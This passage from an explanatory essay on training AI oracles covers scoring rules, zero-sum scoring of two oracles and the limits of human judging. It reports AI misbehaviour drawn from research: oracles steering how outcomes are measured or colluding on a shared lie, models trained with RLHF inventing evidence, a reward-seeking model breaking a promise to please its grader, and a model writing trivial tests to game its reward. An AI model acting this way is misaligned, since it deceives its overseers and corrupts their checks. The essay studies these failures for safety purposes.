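Their second result describes every proper rule, again apart from edge cases. Each one amounts to giving or selling the oracle shares in the asker's project, which pay in proportion to the value the asker obtains. The prices can't depend on which option the oracle recommends. If the price rises with each share, the oracle buys until the next share costs as much as it expects that share to pay, so the number it buys reveals the value it expects. Giving the oracle a fixed number of shares is simpler and still rewards the best recommendation, but gives it no incentive to estimate the value honestly.

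The rule for naming the most common flu strain, which pays 2p − p² for a correct answer and −p² for a wrong one, also works here. Let p be the reported chance that the recommended campaign will succeed. The reward is the same as if the oracle bought 2p shares for p² in total, with each share paying 1 if the campaign succeeds. If the oracle recommends A and honestly reports 0.6, it buys 1.2 shares, which cost 0.36 and pay 0.72 on average, for a net gain of 0.36. The most it can expect from recommending B is 0.01, and if it recommends B but reports 0.6, it loses 0.24 on average. It therefore does best by recommending A.

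These results imply that an adviser has a strict incentive to recommend the best option only if it has a stake in the outcome. A flat fee is technically proper, but it gives the adviser no reason to prefer good advice to bad. The theorem allows the stake to be small, since halving every reward doesn't change which recommendation earns the most. A human consultant with a small stake may still care more about salary or reputation, but for an oracle trained on this reward alone, even a small stake determines which recommendations training strengthens.

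The oracle then has an incentive to control the asker's results and how the asker measures them. If the agency counts only confirmed flu admissions, a campaign that discourages hospitals from testing could raise the value of the shares as much as one that prevents flu. The theorem doesn't address this problem, because it takes the asker's valuation of each outcome as given.

Hudson objects that people often find it difficult to specify how much they value each outcome. The agency can reduce this problem by waiting to rate the one result that actually occurs, which may be easier than comparing many possible results and their probabilities before choosing. But Hudson also warns that an outcome may change what people value or prevent them from reporting their values honestly. Waiting makes this worse, because the people who rate the result will be the ones it has affected.

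Oesterheld and Conitzer extend their results to panels of advisers, assuming that any adviser's information could still overturn what the others have reported. No adviser may profit when the project fails, so the rules must prohibit advisers from betting against it by short-selling shares. The asker also can't reward advisers according to how much their evidence changed the decision. If two pieces of evidence imply the same expected results, advisers must receive the same expected reward for either one, even if only one of them changed the decision.

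### Scoring two oracles against each other

Hudson's method keeps the forecasts for every option and doesn't require the designers to assign values to outcomes. Two oracles forecast the results of the same options. After the asker tries one option, each oracle's reward is the other's loss on that option minus its own, so the two rewards add up to zero.

If both oracles are honest, each gets zero reward whichever campaign the agency runs. B is still easier to predict than A, but this is true for both oracles, so neither gains by steering the agency towards B.

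The agency also needs a rule for when the oracles disagree. In Hudson's main version, it believes the more favourable forecast for each option. An oracle can then score higher by abandoning a shared lie, whether the lie understates or overstates an option's chances. Suppose both oracles report 0.05 for A, so the agency chooses B and both score zero. If one switches to the honest 0.6, the agency chooses A and the honest oracle wins by 0.3025. If instead both report 0.9 for B and one switches to the honest 0.1, the agency still believes the other and runs B, and the honest oracle wins by 0.64.

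Hudson proves the general result for oracles that both know the true probabilities. In every equilibrium, where neither oracle could score better by changing only its own report, the asker takes the best option and both oracles are honest about it. Averaging the two forecasts also works if the asker's preferences satisfy a standard consistency condition. Hudson also proves that only zero-sum scores achieve this among symmetric rules, so developers are unlikely to create the right incentive by accident.

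Forecasts for rejected options are less protected against lying, because an oracle that lies about B may lose nothing, even though it gains nothing. Its rival could expose the false report only by rating B above 0.6, so that the agency runs B. That forecast would be wrong by more than 0.5, so the rival would lose more than it gained. In this example, the oracles could therefore report anything below 0.6 for B. If B's true chance were 0.5, the rival could get the agency to choose B with a forecast that was wrong by just over 0.1, so it could profitably expose any report clearly below 0.4.

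An asker who wants honest forecasts for several options can choose among them at random. Unlike in Chen and colleagues' method, the asker can leave out any option it would be unwilling to take if it knew the true probabilities.

The options also have to be specific. Hudson describes a professor who asks for forecasts about nearby restaurants without saying what they would order. A forecast that the professor won't enjoy the meal might lead them to order something cheap, which could make the forecast come true. Listing every dish would reduce this influence but produce many more options. Hudson shows that the asker can preserve the incentive for honesty while searching a long list by repeatedly splitting it in half and asking which half to choose from. For 1,024 options, this takes ten comparisons.

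Hudson tested the method in a simulation with eight actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialised neural network supplied the true probabilities. A simulated user with random preferences usually chose actions that the forecasts favoured, but every action had some chance of being chosen. Hudson trained the forecasting models to take account of how their forecasts affected the user's choice.

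With ordinary scores, the models became very accurate about the action the user chose. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the user's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scores, both kinds of accuracy kept rising, and so did the user's results. In a second experiment, Hudson started with a model that had already learned to manipulate the user. Zero-sum training reduced the manipulation fastest when the two competing forecasts came from slightly different versions of the same model.

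These results held when Hudson gave only actions with above-median predicted value a chance of being chosen, which is closer to how a cautious agency would choose. But the simulated user was a simple formula and each model competed with a version of itself, so the experiments provide little evidence about oracles that know different things.

Such differences can bring back the incentive to lie. Suppose one oracle knows the true probabilities, while the other reports 0.4 for A and 0.5 for B. If the first oracle is honest, the agency chooses A, and the first oracle wins by 0.2² = 0.04. If it instead reports 0.05 for A and stays honest about B, the highest forecast for A is 0.4, below the 0.5 for B, so the agency chooses B. The first oracle then wins by 0.4² = 0.16. It gains by leading the agency to the worse campaign because its rival's forecast is less accurate there. Hudson leaves the case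 of different information to future work.

Cooperation between the oracles is another danger. Two low-bandwidth oracles could each supply half of a harmful message. Zero-sum scores remove the incentive to do this, since one oracle can gain only what the other loses, but they don't penalize cooperation. If both oracles report 0.05 for A, each earns zero, the same as if both were honest. An oracle whose only aim was a high score would report honestly instead and gain 0.3025. But two oracles that had acquired another aim in training, such as making the world more predictable, could both keep misreporting without losing any reward.

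Using two copies of one model ensures that both have the same information, but it may make cooperation more likely. The proof assumes that each oracle treats the other's report as fixed. A model that took its own choice as evidence of its copy's might keep cooperating, because it would expect the copy to stop if it did. Separately trained models would have less reason to expect their choices to match, but they are more likely to know different things.

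Ordinary gradient training would correct a shared lie about A if the agency ever tried A, even though the scores are tied. But the lie keeps the agency from trying A. Occasional random trials would reveal the lie, as they could in Hudson's simulation, but the agency would have to run a campaign that both oracles had said would almost certainly fail.

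## When an answer that is judged good is good

The methods so far score an answer against an event, such as a bank failure or a winter's flu admissions. For many answers no event will ever settle the matter, and for others people cannot wait for one. Someone then has to read the answer and rate it, and the rating becomes the reward. The case for training an oracle this way rests on three premises:

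1. Checking an answer is easier than producing one.
2. A careful judge therefore makes few mistakes, even about answers that the judge could not have written.
3. Training does not steer the oracle towards those mistakes.

If all three conditions hold, nearly all highly rewarded answers are good. But the conditions hold much better for some kinds of answer than for others.

### Finding one flaw and ruling out all of them

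A solution to a Rubik's Cube fits the first premise perfectly, while a flu plan fits it less well. The panel needs to find only one serious flaw to reject the plan, but must rule out every serious flaw to approve it. If someone points out that the plan needs twice as many nurses as the region employs, the panel can confirm this in minutes. Noticing the shortage without being told may take as much knowledge of hospitals as writing the plan did.

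Cryptographers face the same problem. Once somebody describes an attack on a cipher, other experts can usually confirm that it works. But they have no general test to show that a practical cipher has no undiscovered weakness, so they trust one only after skilled people have spent years failing to break it. Learning to judge ciphers has probably taken far more effort than designing any single cipher.

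A judge who recognises some good answers may still approve bad ones, and when training an oracle, that is a worse fault than rejecting good ones. If the judge wrongly rejects nine good plans in ten, the oracle can write more plans, which only takes more computing time. But when the judge approves a bad plan, training makes similar plans more common.

Even a panel that rarely errs may approve mostly bad plans. Suppose it approves 90% of good plans and 5% of bad ones. If one plan in ten is good, the share of approved plans that are good is

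(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.67.

If only one plan in a thousand is good, the same calculation gives a probability of less than 0.02 that a plan judged good is good. So a low error rate is enough for easy questions, where most answers are good anyway, but not for the hard questions people would most like an oracle to answer.

### What optimisation does to a judge's mistakes

That calculation assumes the panel sees a fixed mixture of good and bad plans, but training changes the mixture. According to Goodhart's law, a measure becomes a worse guide once people start optimising for it.

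Suppose the panel's score for a plan is its true quality plus a random error, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One plan in a thousand also contains a misleading chart, and the panel gives every such plan a score of 10 although its true quality is 0. The agency asks for a number of plans and keeps the one with the highest score.

| Plans compared | Chance that the winner has the misleading chart | Average quality of the winner |
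|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.0 |

A little selection helps, because high-scoring plans are usually better. With more selection, the top-scoring plan almost always exploits the panel's worst mistake. Reinforcement learning could reach this point with fewer plans, because once a plan with the chart scores 10, training makes the chart more common.

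Random error alone would not have this effect. Without the chart, the winner's average quality would keep rising, to about 2.7 with 10,000 plans. The third premise therefore depends on whether the judge has large blind spots that the system can find and exploit. This varies greatly with what the judge is checking.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematical proofs come closest to satisfying all three premises. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, usually by computer, against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is the most popular program for this among mathematicians. Developers can give a system a reward of 1 if Lean accepts its proof and 0 if not, so confident prose and invented references don't affect the reward.

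Until recently, people had to write formal proofs by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026, AI made writing such proofs routine. Hales reports that an Anthropic project on Fermat's Last Theorem produced 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days.

Lean checks only whether a proof establishes the statement someone typed in. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and is false. The theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The two-line version is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

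This slip is harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement unless Lean itself has a fault. A slip that makes the statement too easy is more dangerous. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026), an independent researcher deliberately misstated Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. His version replaced exact equality with a subtraction that cannot go below zero. The primes 3 and 3 then count as a solution for 20, because 6 minus 20 comes out as 0. All six independent checks he ran accepted the proof. In reality, 3 and 3 add up to only one of the 999,998 even numbers he tested, which is 6.

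An oracle rewarded for accepted proofs would gain from such a misstatement if it could write the statement itself. Designers can prevent this by writing the statement first. That takes one line for Goldbach's conjecture, but often much more in modern mathematics. Xena describes a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions missing from Lean's standard library. An AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, and the blog's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the hardest ones. The best evidence that the statement is right is that the system proved it. That is reasonable evidence for a classification, since a wrong entry in the list would probably make the theorem false and block the proof, but a proof of the altered Goldbach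 conjecture would be no evidence that it was stated correctly.

In October 2026, for example, OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. It gave the proof to a committee of five outside experts, who withheld it from the public while they examined it, including whether its definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones. In their statement of 25 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), they wrote that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid. The hard question was whether OpenAI had proved the theorem it announced. OpenAI's first formal statement of the theorem was slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The experts wrote stronger tests, and the proof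 passed them.

Readers can also misunderstand what a batch of formal proofs covers. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, many of them with Lean code. According to Xena, for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. OpenAI never claimed that it did. In one case the paper proves a conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in the code is a corollary from the same paper. And when OpenAI published its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, it narrowed the claim it had announced earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*.

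A correct proof of the right statement may still not give mathematicians what they wanted. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), 25 Fields medalists accept that AI can solve major open problems, but call solving them "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new insight, because people could not do it without new ideas, which others then simplified and taught. Once companies treat solved problems as a benchmark, a solution may no longer be a sign of insight. This is Goodhart's law, and it applies even if the judge makes no mistakes about correctness, because an accepted proof earns the same reward whether it explains why the theorem is true or consists of millions of lines that nobody will read.

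Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he argues that ideas of mathematical understanding have changed before, for example with computer-assisted proofs and with proofs too long for one person to absorb. He adds that groups of mathematicians may need to interpret what AI produces, as they already do with difficult human work. They may well be able to, but they would do it after the reward is given, so training would not favour proofs that are easier to interpret unless developers scored that too.

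### Code and factual answers

For most computer programs, tests are the nearest thing to a proof checker. They run automatically and their results don't depend on the programmer's explanations, but they cover only some of the inputs a program might receive. If a program fails on 1% of inputs, 34 randomly chosen tests will all miss the fault about 71% of the time. Tests could miss faults even more often in an optimised program, if training rewards it for handling the kinds of input that testers tend to choose.

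How easily a judge can check a factual answer depends on how easily they can check its sources. For example, a judge who has a hospital's records can check an answer about how many patients it admitted last winter. Without the records, the judge has only the answer and an argument for it, and must rely on how convincing the argument sounds.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examines, for both kinds of output, whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) teaches a model to be right or only to look right. RLHF usually starts with people rating a model's outputs. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings, and its predictions serve as the reward.

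For factual answers, a model with 7 billion parameters was given questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments). It chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The reward model had learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments in one version of the experiment, and from general preferences between chatbot replies in another. For programming, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark, because people in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

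The researchers then paid 35 people to evaluate the answers, with three minutes for each answer, and ten students to evaluate the programs, with ten minutes for each program. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
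| Questions, specialised reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings, but correctness barely changed. With the specialised reward model, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's answers, which is worse than tossing a coin. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not putting in less effort.

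The trained question-answerer invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often when defending wrong answers. The trained programmer wrote tangled, less readable code. One of its wrong programs passed all the tests that an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's wrong program for the same problem was clearer and passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but often failed the evaluator's first test. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded correctness directly, the model was correct more often, and its wrong outputs misled people much less often.

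Later work weakens this evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models were never given the story each question was about, so they could not reliably reward correct answers. The question-answering model was given only a short opening passage, which in about 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. The model could therefore learn to argue well without learning to answer correctly. In a rerun, the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

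Chandna and colleagues repeated the version with the general reward model, using a newer language model and giving both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, instead of falling as reward rose. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or rerun the other two settings. They found milder flaws in the programming task, where the model saw only part of the problem in roughly a third of cases.

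Wen and colleagues replied in the LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, that common training software also cuts long texts and that withholding the story imitated people who have no time to read it. But the original paper mentioned neither choice and presented the set-up as standard practice. Its figures are therefore poor evidence of how much ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead.

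Together, the two sets of results support the narrower conclusion that training improved accuracy when the model could read the story and the judge could compare the answer with it, but improved persuasion when neither had access to it. A health agency's panel judging a plan for the coming winter would often have nothing to check the plan against. Unlike the model that couldn't read the story, an oracle might know more than the panel, but a reward for sounding right would give it little reason to use that knowledge.

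### Learning what the grader rewards

A model could earn high rewards by aiming for good answers or by working out which answers the grader (the person or program scoring it) will rate highly. The two kinds of model score the same until the grader makes a mistake. For example, nobody could tell the two flu oracles apart until the agency miscounted.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell them apart by changing what a model believes about its grader. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of a model on different invented documents. One copy read that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other read the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. If the copies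 behaved differently, their beliefs about the grader were affecting what they did. Telling the models directly what the grader wanted would have been less informative, because a capable model might recognise the test.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap between the two rates grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

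The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any documents, so the main change was the fall to 9%. This suggests that its honesty depended on whether it expected honesty to earn a reward. In 14 coding evaluations, the researchers also looked at small style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Later versions tended to side more with the grader against users or developers. The versions differed much less when the documents set users against developers without mentioning the grader.

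This is direct evidence against the third premise, at least for this training run. A model that adapts to the grader's preferences would also adapt to the grader's mistakes, if it knew about them. In one transcript, which the researchers describe as cherry-picked, a user asked for an odd number. The model could see from accompanying data that the grader rewarded even numbers, and it ignored the user's request in order to satisfy the grader.

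The study does not measure how often released models do this, because developers normally add safety training. It also gave the models their beliefs about the grader, and a model would find it harder to discover a human judge's blind spots without that help. But the result shows a limit on what developers can achieve by collecting more examples. If the grader judges all the new examples correctly, a model that follows the grader will score just as well on them as one that aims for good answers.

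### Advice on strategy and research

Strategic and research advice is the hardest kind of output to check. The panel cannot test a ten-year vaccination strategy before judging it, and a research proposal may depend on ideas that nobody has tested. Reviewers can also overrate ideas that promise a great deal, even when nothing is deliberately trying to persuade them.

One argument for pessimism is that convincing answers may vastly outnumber good ones. Suppose 2²⁰⁰ ten-page research plans would convince a reviewer, and only 2¹⁰⁰ of them would work. A plan chosen at random from the convincing ones would work with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which is practically zero. Selecting harder for plans that convince this reviewer would not help, because all 2²⁰⁰ already do, so something else would have to select for plans that work.

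This count shows that approval alone can't guarantee a good plan. It doesn't show how likely an oracle is to go wrong, because an oracle does not draw plans at random. A similar count would make human researchers look unreliable, since most of the convincing papers they could write are wrong. But the papers they do write are often right because they are usually trying to be right, and their reviewers rely on this without noticing. Human proposals contain honest mistakes, but people rarely select them from thousands of attempts for their ability to get past a reviewer.

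The disagreement is therefore about whether faking good work becomes harder than doing it as the judge gets more time and help. Faking is clearly easier when the review lasts ten minutes. A panel that spends a month on a flu plan, reruns its calculations and invites rival modellers to attack it would be much harder to fool. As scrutiny increases, an oracle would probably reach a point where writing a sound plan is easier than defending one that only looks sound. That point should come sooner in epidemiology, where modellers can rerun analyses on data, than in philosophy, where experts have disagreed about basic arguments for centuries.

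Chess is a useful setting for studying this because each game has a definite result. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes giving a player an adviser that is much stronger at chess. The adviser either tries to help the player win or tries to deceive the player into losing. The player knows the probability of each but not which kind of adviser they have.

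A player who cannot judge the advice at all should sometimes still follow it. If a prize lies behind one of ten doors and the adviser has a 20% chance of being helpful, the player wins 20% of the time by following the advice and 10% by guessing. The interesting cases are when the player can partly evaluate the advice and loses by following it blindly.

Miller and colleagues suggest training four programs through repeated play: the player, the two advisers and an opponent that has no information about them. The player would choose a move before receiving any advice, and could then only keep it or switch to one that the adviser suggested, which would show whether the advice had an effect. The experimenters would then lower the probability that the adviser is helpful until the player started to ignore the advice. If that happened at 40%, it would suggest that untrusted oracles are less useful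 than if it happened at 20%.

Obviously bad moves would expose the deceptive adviser, so it must suggest moves that look strong but turn out badly several moves later. If it builds trust with good moves first, the player may reach a position that is easy to win without further help. The best moves in chess can look very strange to people, so the helpful adviser may have to suggest weaker moves that the player can recognise as good. The deceptive adviser can also say anything the helpful adviser says to prove its good intentions.

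The proposal reports no games, so it gives no evidence about which adviser would prevail. An oracle trained on approval would also differ from both advisers, because it would have no reason either to make the player lose or to suggest a winning move that looked bad. The helpful adviser's problem shows that, even without deception, a reward for approval limits the oracle to advice that its judge can appreciate.

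### Helping the judge

Developers can respond by training a system to produce work that is easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a large model to solve school mathematics problems and a much smaller one to judge the solutions. In some rounds, the large model was rewarded for correct solutions that the small model accepted. In others, it was rewarded for wrong solutions that fooled the small model, which then trained on those mistakes. As training went on, people with little time became better at judging the helpful solutions but worse at judging the deliberately misleading ones, even though the small model, not a person, had set the reward. By contrast, training only for correct answers made solutions harder for people to follow.

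This works for school mathematics because the researchers know the right answers and can therefore tell the small model which solutions are wrong. They have no such answers for a flu plan, so they would have to hope that a judge trained on checkable questions also recognises misleading arguments about the plan.

A second model can also criticise the answer, so that the judge only has to confirm a flaw, which is usually easier than finding one. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) trained a model to point out errors in code. Raters preferred its criticisms to those written by people in 63% of cases where the errors had occurred naturally in a language model's code. The critic also reported some problems that did not exist. Rewarding criticism for being convincing naturally leads to this, because an invented flaw can impress a judge as much as a real one.

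In a debate, two models argue for different answers, and a judge rewards the more convincing one. Making a false claim is risky because the opponent gains by refuting it. Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about stories that the judges could not read. The debaters could quote from the stories, and software marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had only the question and the possible answers.

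Those questions came from the same collection that Wen and colleagues used. In their experiment, judges without the story rewarded empty persuasion, and the reward models had neither an opposing argument nor verified quotations. This suggests that a judge can do without the full facts if a person or model motivated to find errors has them and the judge can verify what they point out.

Debate is weaker where either condition fails. A flaw may depend on mathematics that the judge cannot follow even after an explanation, or be in an argument too long for either side to isolate it. Two copies of the same model may miss the same flaw. They might also cooperate if both had acquired some other aim, as two oracles with opposing scores could. In 2024 Wen and colleagues noted that researchers had rarely tested ways of helping judges against subtle errors that mislead people, the kind that optimising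 for approval would be expected to produce.

A more ambitious proposal, meant for systems much more capable than today's, restricts the forms of argument that can earn a reward. The oracle must break its case into a network of small pieces, each either an assumption or a single step of reasoning. Every piece must fit one of a few approved templates. One template might be "all A are B, this is an A, so this is a B". A program predicts whether careful human reviewers would accept each piece, and a scoring rule combines the predictions. Developers can check the predictions by showing some pieces to real reviewers.

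The developers then ask the oracle to argue for a claim and, separately, for its opposite. Suppose it produces one network implying that closing schools would halve flu admissions and another implying that it would not, and both score highly. At least one must be wrong, so the developers know the scoring rule is unreliable even if they don't know which network is right. They can tighten the templates and try again. Other AI systems could search for better scoring rules, but only among short, general ones, which have little room to favour particular conclusions. As a further test, if one rule that meets these requirements gives a conclusion a high score, another such rule should not give a high score to a conclusion that contradicts it.

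Passing the test does not show that the high-scoring conclusions are true. If reviewers all share a false belief about how flu spreads, they will accept arguments that follow from it and reject arguments against it, so only the wrong side will score highly. A short scoring rule doesn't prevent this, because the error is in the reviewers' answers. Supporters of the proposal accept that consistency is necessary but not sufficient. They would also test whether false conclusions can score highly on questions with known answers, and they argue that a general rule is unlikely to work on all of those questions and fail only where nobody can check. That argument is stronger for claims about software, which developers can check by running the program, than for claims about schools and flu.

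The test also requires the oracle to argue as well as it can for both sides. An oracle that could defend a false claim but held back would make a faulty scoring rule look sound. The proposal assumes that each system tries to maximise its score on every request and leaves open how to train one that does.

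## Judging a plan before or after it is carried out

When the health agency's panel rates a flu plan in October, it has to guess how the winter will go. It could instead wait until spring and rate the result. The timing affects which mistakes the reward encourages, and researchers disagree about which of them are worse.

Foresight approval is a reward from a judge who rates a plan before its results are known. If U(x) is the value the judge places on a result x, the reward is

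F(plan) = the value of U(x) that the judge expects after reading the plan.

Hindsight reward depends on what happened after people followed the plan, or on a simulation of what would happen:

H(plan) = U(x) for the result x that somebody recorded or simulated.

A plan's wording can raise F just by changing what the judge expects, but a plan can raise H only by changing the result or the record of it.

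Suppose the agency cares only about how far flu admissions fall, and the oracle could propose any of these plans:

| Plan | Cut the panel expects | Cut in the records | Real cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinate schoolchildren, with an honest estimate | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Vaccinate schoolchildren, with invented studies | 40% | 15% | 15% |
| New admission forms that lead hospitals to test fewer patients for flu | 5% | 30% | 0% |
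| An odd school timetable that slows the virus for reasons the panel can't follow | 2% | 25% | 25% |

Foresight approval gives the highest reward to the invented studies. Hindsight reward gives them no advantage over the honest estimate, but it favours the new forms, which prevent no flu at all. It would also reward the odd timetable, the best plan of the four, which the panel would have rejected. (The agency can carry out only one or two plans each winter, so hindsight also leaves the others unscored.)

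### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano proposed foresight approval in 2014 as an alternative to giving an AI system a goal. His essay *Approval directed agents*, on Arbital, describes an agent called Arthur who works for a person called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh doesn't have to rate every action, because Arthur acts on predicted ratings.

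Arthur acts only when an action looks good to both him and Hugh, so the less able of the two limits the quality of his decisions. In chess, he would play the moves Hugh thinks are good, even if they aren't. Christiano expected to loosen this limit by imagining a better-equipped Hugh, who has hours for each decision, powerful computers, many assistants or even the benefit of hindsight. Because it allowed hindsight, his proposal was broader than foresight approval as defined here. He was wary of imagining a Hugh who thinks for a very long time, because long reflection might change Hugh's priorities unpredictably.

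Hugh also has to rate risky actions carefully. Suppose Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. He believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the better action and 0 to the other, Arthur expects 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for staying, so he crosses. Christiano suggests that Hugh should either rate actions by what Arthur could know at the time or make the ratings reflect how bad each outcome would be. If crossing safely is worth 1 point and a collapse costs 1,000, the expected rating for crossing is 0.99 − 10, or about −9, so Arthur stays. A flu panel that only picked its favourite plan would make the same mistake with a campaign that works in 99 winters out of 100 and causes a deadly drug shortage in the other.

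Christiano argued that this design fails gracefully. If Hugh doesn't care and rates actions carelessly, Arthur becomes half-hearted, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal might secretly work against its users. This is too optimistic for a system that searches hard for high ratings, since it may find actions that Hugh overrates. Christiano recognised this, and suggested that Arthur's internal decisions should also follow Hugh's approval, so that Arthur never searches for Hugh's errors. Today's training doesn't provide this protection, because developers who train a neural network on ratings of its finished plans don't rate its internal calculations.

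### Adding approval and training one step at a time

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind turned the idea into a training method called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It applies to multi-step tasks, where each step is one output followed by a reward or some response from the world.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to choose each step i so as to maximise the expected value of

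r_i + γr_(i+1) + γ²r_(i+2) + …,

where r_i is the reward for that step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA instead trains each step to maximise

r_I + r_A.

Here r_I is the immediate reward for the step, and is often zero until the task is finished. The approval, r_A, is an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The system can still learn to take steps whose benefits come later, but only if the overseer expects those benefits.

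Suppose the flu oracle first advises hospitals how to count admissions and then writes a plan, which the agency scores using that count. The panel gives a thorough count an approval of 0.8 and a loose one 0.7. The plan would later score 0.5 with the thorough count and 0.9 with the loose one. Ordinary training with γ equal to 1 rewards the advice with the sum of approval and later score, which is 1.3 for the thorough count and 1.6 for the loose one, so the oracle learns to recommend the loose count. MONA rewards the advice with the approval alone, so the oracle learns to recommend the thorough count. This works even if the panel does not realise that the loose count is a trick, as long as it rates that count slightly lower.

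Farquhar and colleagues state this as a theorem about control incentives. At each step, a MONA system has a control incentive over the state that the step immediately produces and over the two rewards for that step. It has none over later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary system has a control incentive over those too. The proof uses a causal diagram, as Everitt and colleagues' test does. In ordinary training, paths of arrows run from the system's decision through every later state to a later reward. In MONA, later rewards don't count towards the decision's objective, so those paths don't reach a reward that the decision is trained to increase.

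The theorem leaves one incentive that matters a great deal for an oracle. The system still gains by controlling the panel's approval, so MONA rewards a plan that misleads the panel. A theorem about incentives also doesn't guarantee how a system will behave. In *MONA*, a forum post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah concede that a route to disaster might happen to look best to people at every step. A system might also have acquired a goal of its own and choose a single step that commits it to pursuing that goal later. Training gives it no reason to do so, but doesn't rule it out.

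The paper also proves that looking one step ahead need not make a system weak. If the approval for each step equals the total reward that a particular expert would go on to earn after that step, a system that maximises immediate reward plus approval at every step does at least as well as the expert. If that expert is the best possible, the system's behaviour is optimal. These results assume that the overseer can state those values accurately, which is the main difficulty in practice.

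An oracle that answers one question per episode has no later steps to exploit. One of the MONA researchers told Filan in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* that RLHF is already close to MONA because developers usually reward one response at a time. For such an oracle, MONA's main lesson is that the rating should not depend on results. The restriction to one step matters once developers train an adviser on projects that take days and many exchanges.

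### Easy tests and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on a programming task in which a model helps write the tests used to grade its own program. They trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, to read a problem, write ten tests for it, and then write a program. A fixed copy of the same model rated the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's reward was mainly the fraction of the model's own tests that it passed. The rating of the tests had only a tenth as much weight as the program's reward.

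The researchers prompted the model to be a bad programmer, because it was already so good at such problems that training could have improved it little. They ran each of the two methods ten times, with the same rewards. The methods differed only in whether the program's reward also reinforced the earlier choice of tests.

Ordinary training produced higher measured reward than MONA but worse programs, as judged by tests the researchers had held back. The ordinarily trained model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial. For a problem about counting items in a list, for example, it might test only an empty list and then write a program that always returns zero.

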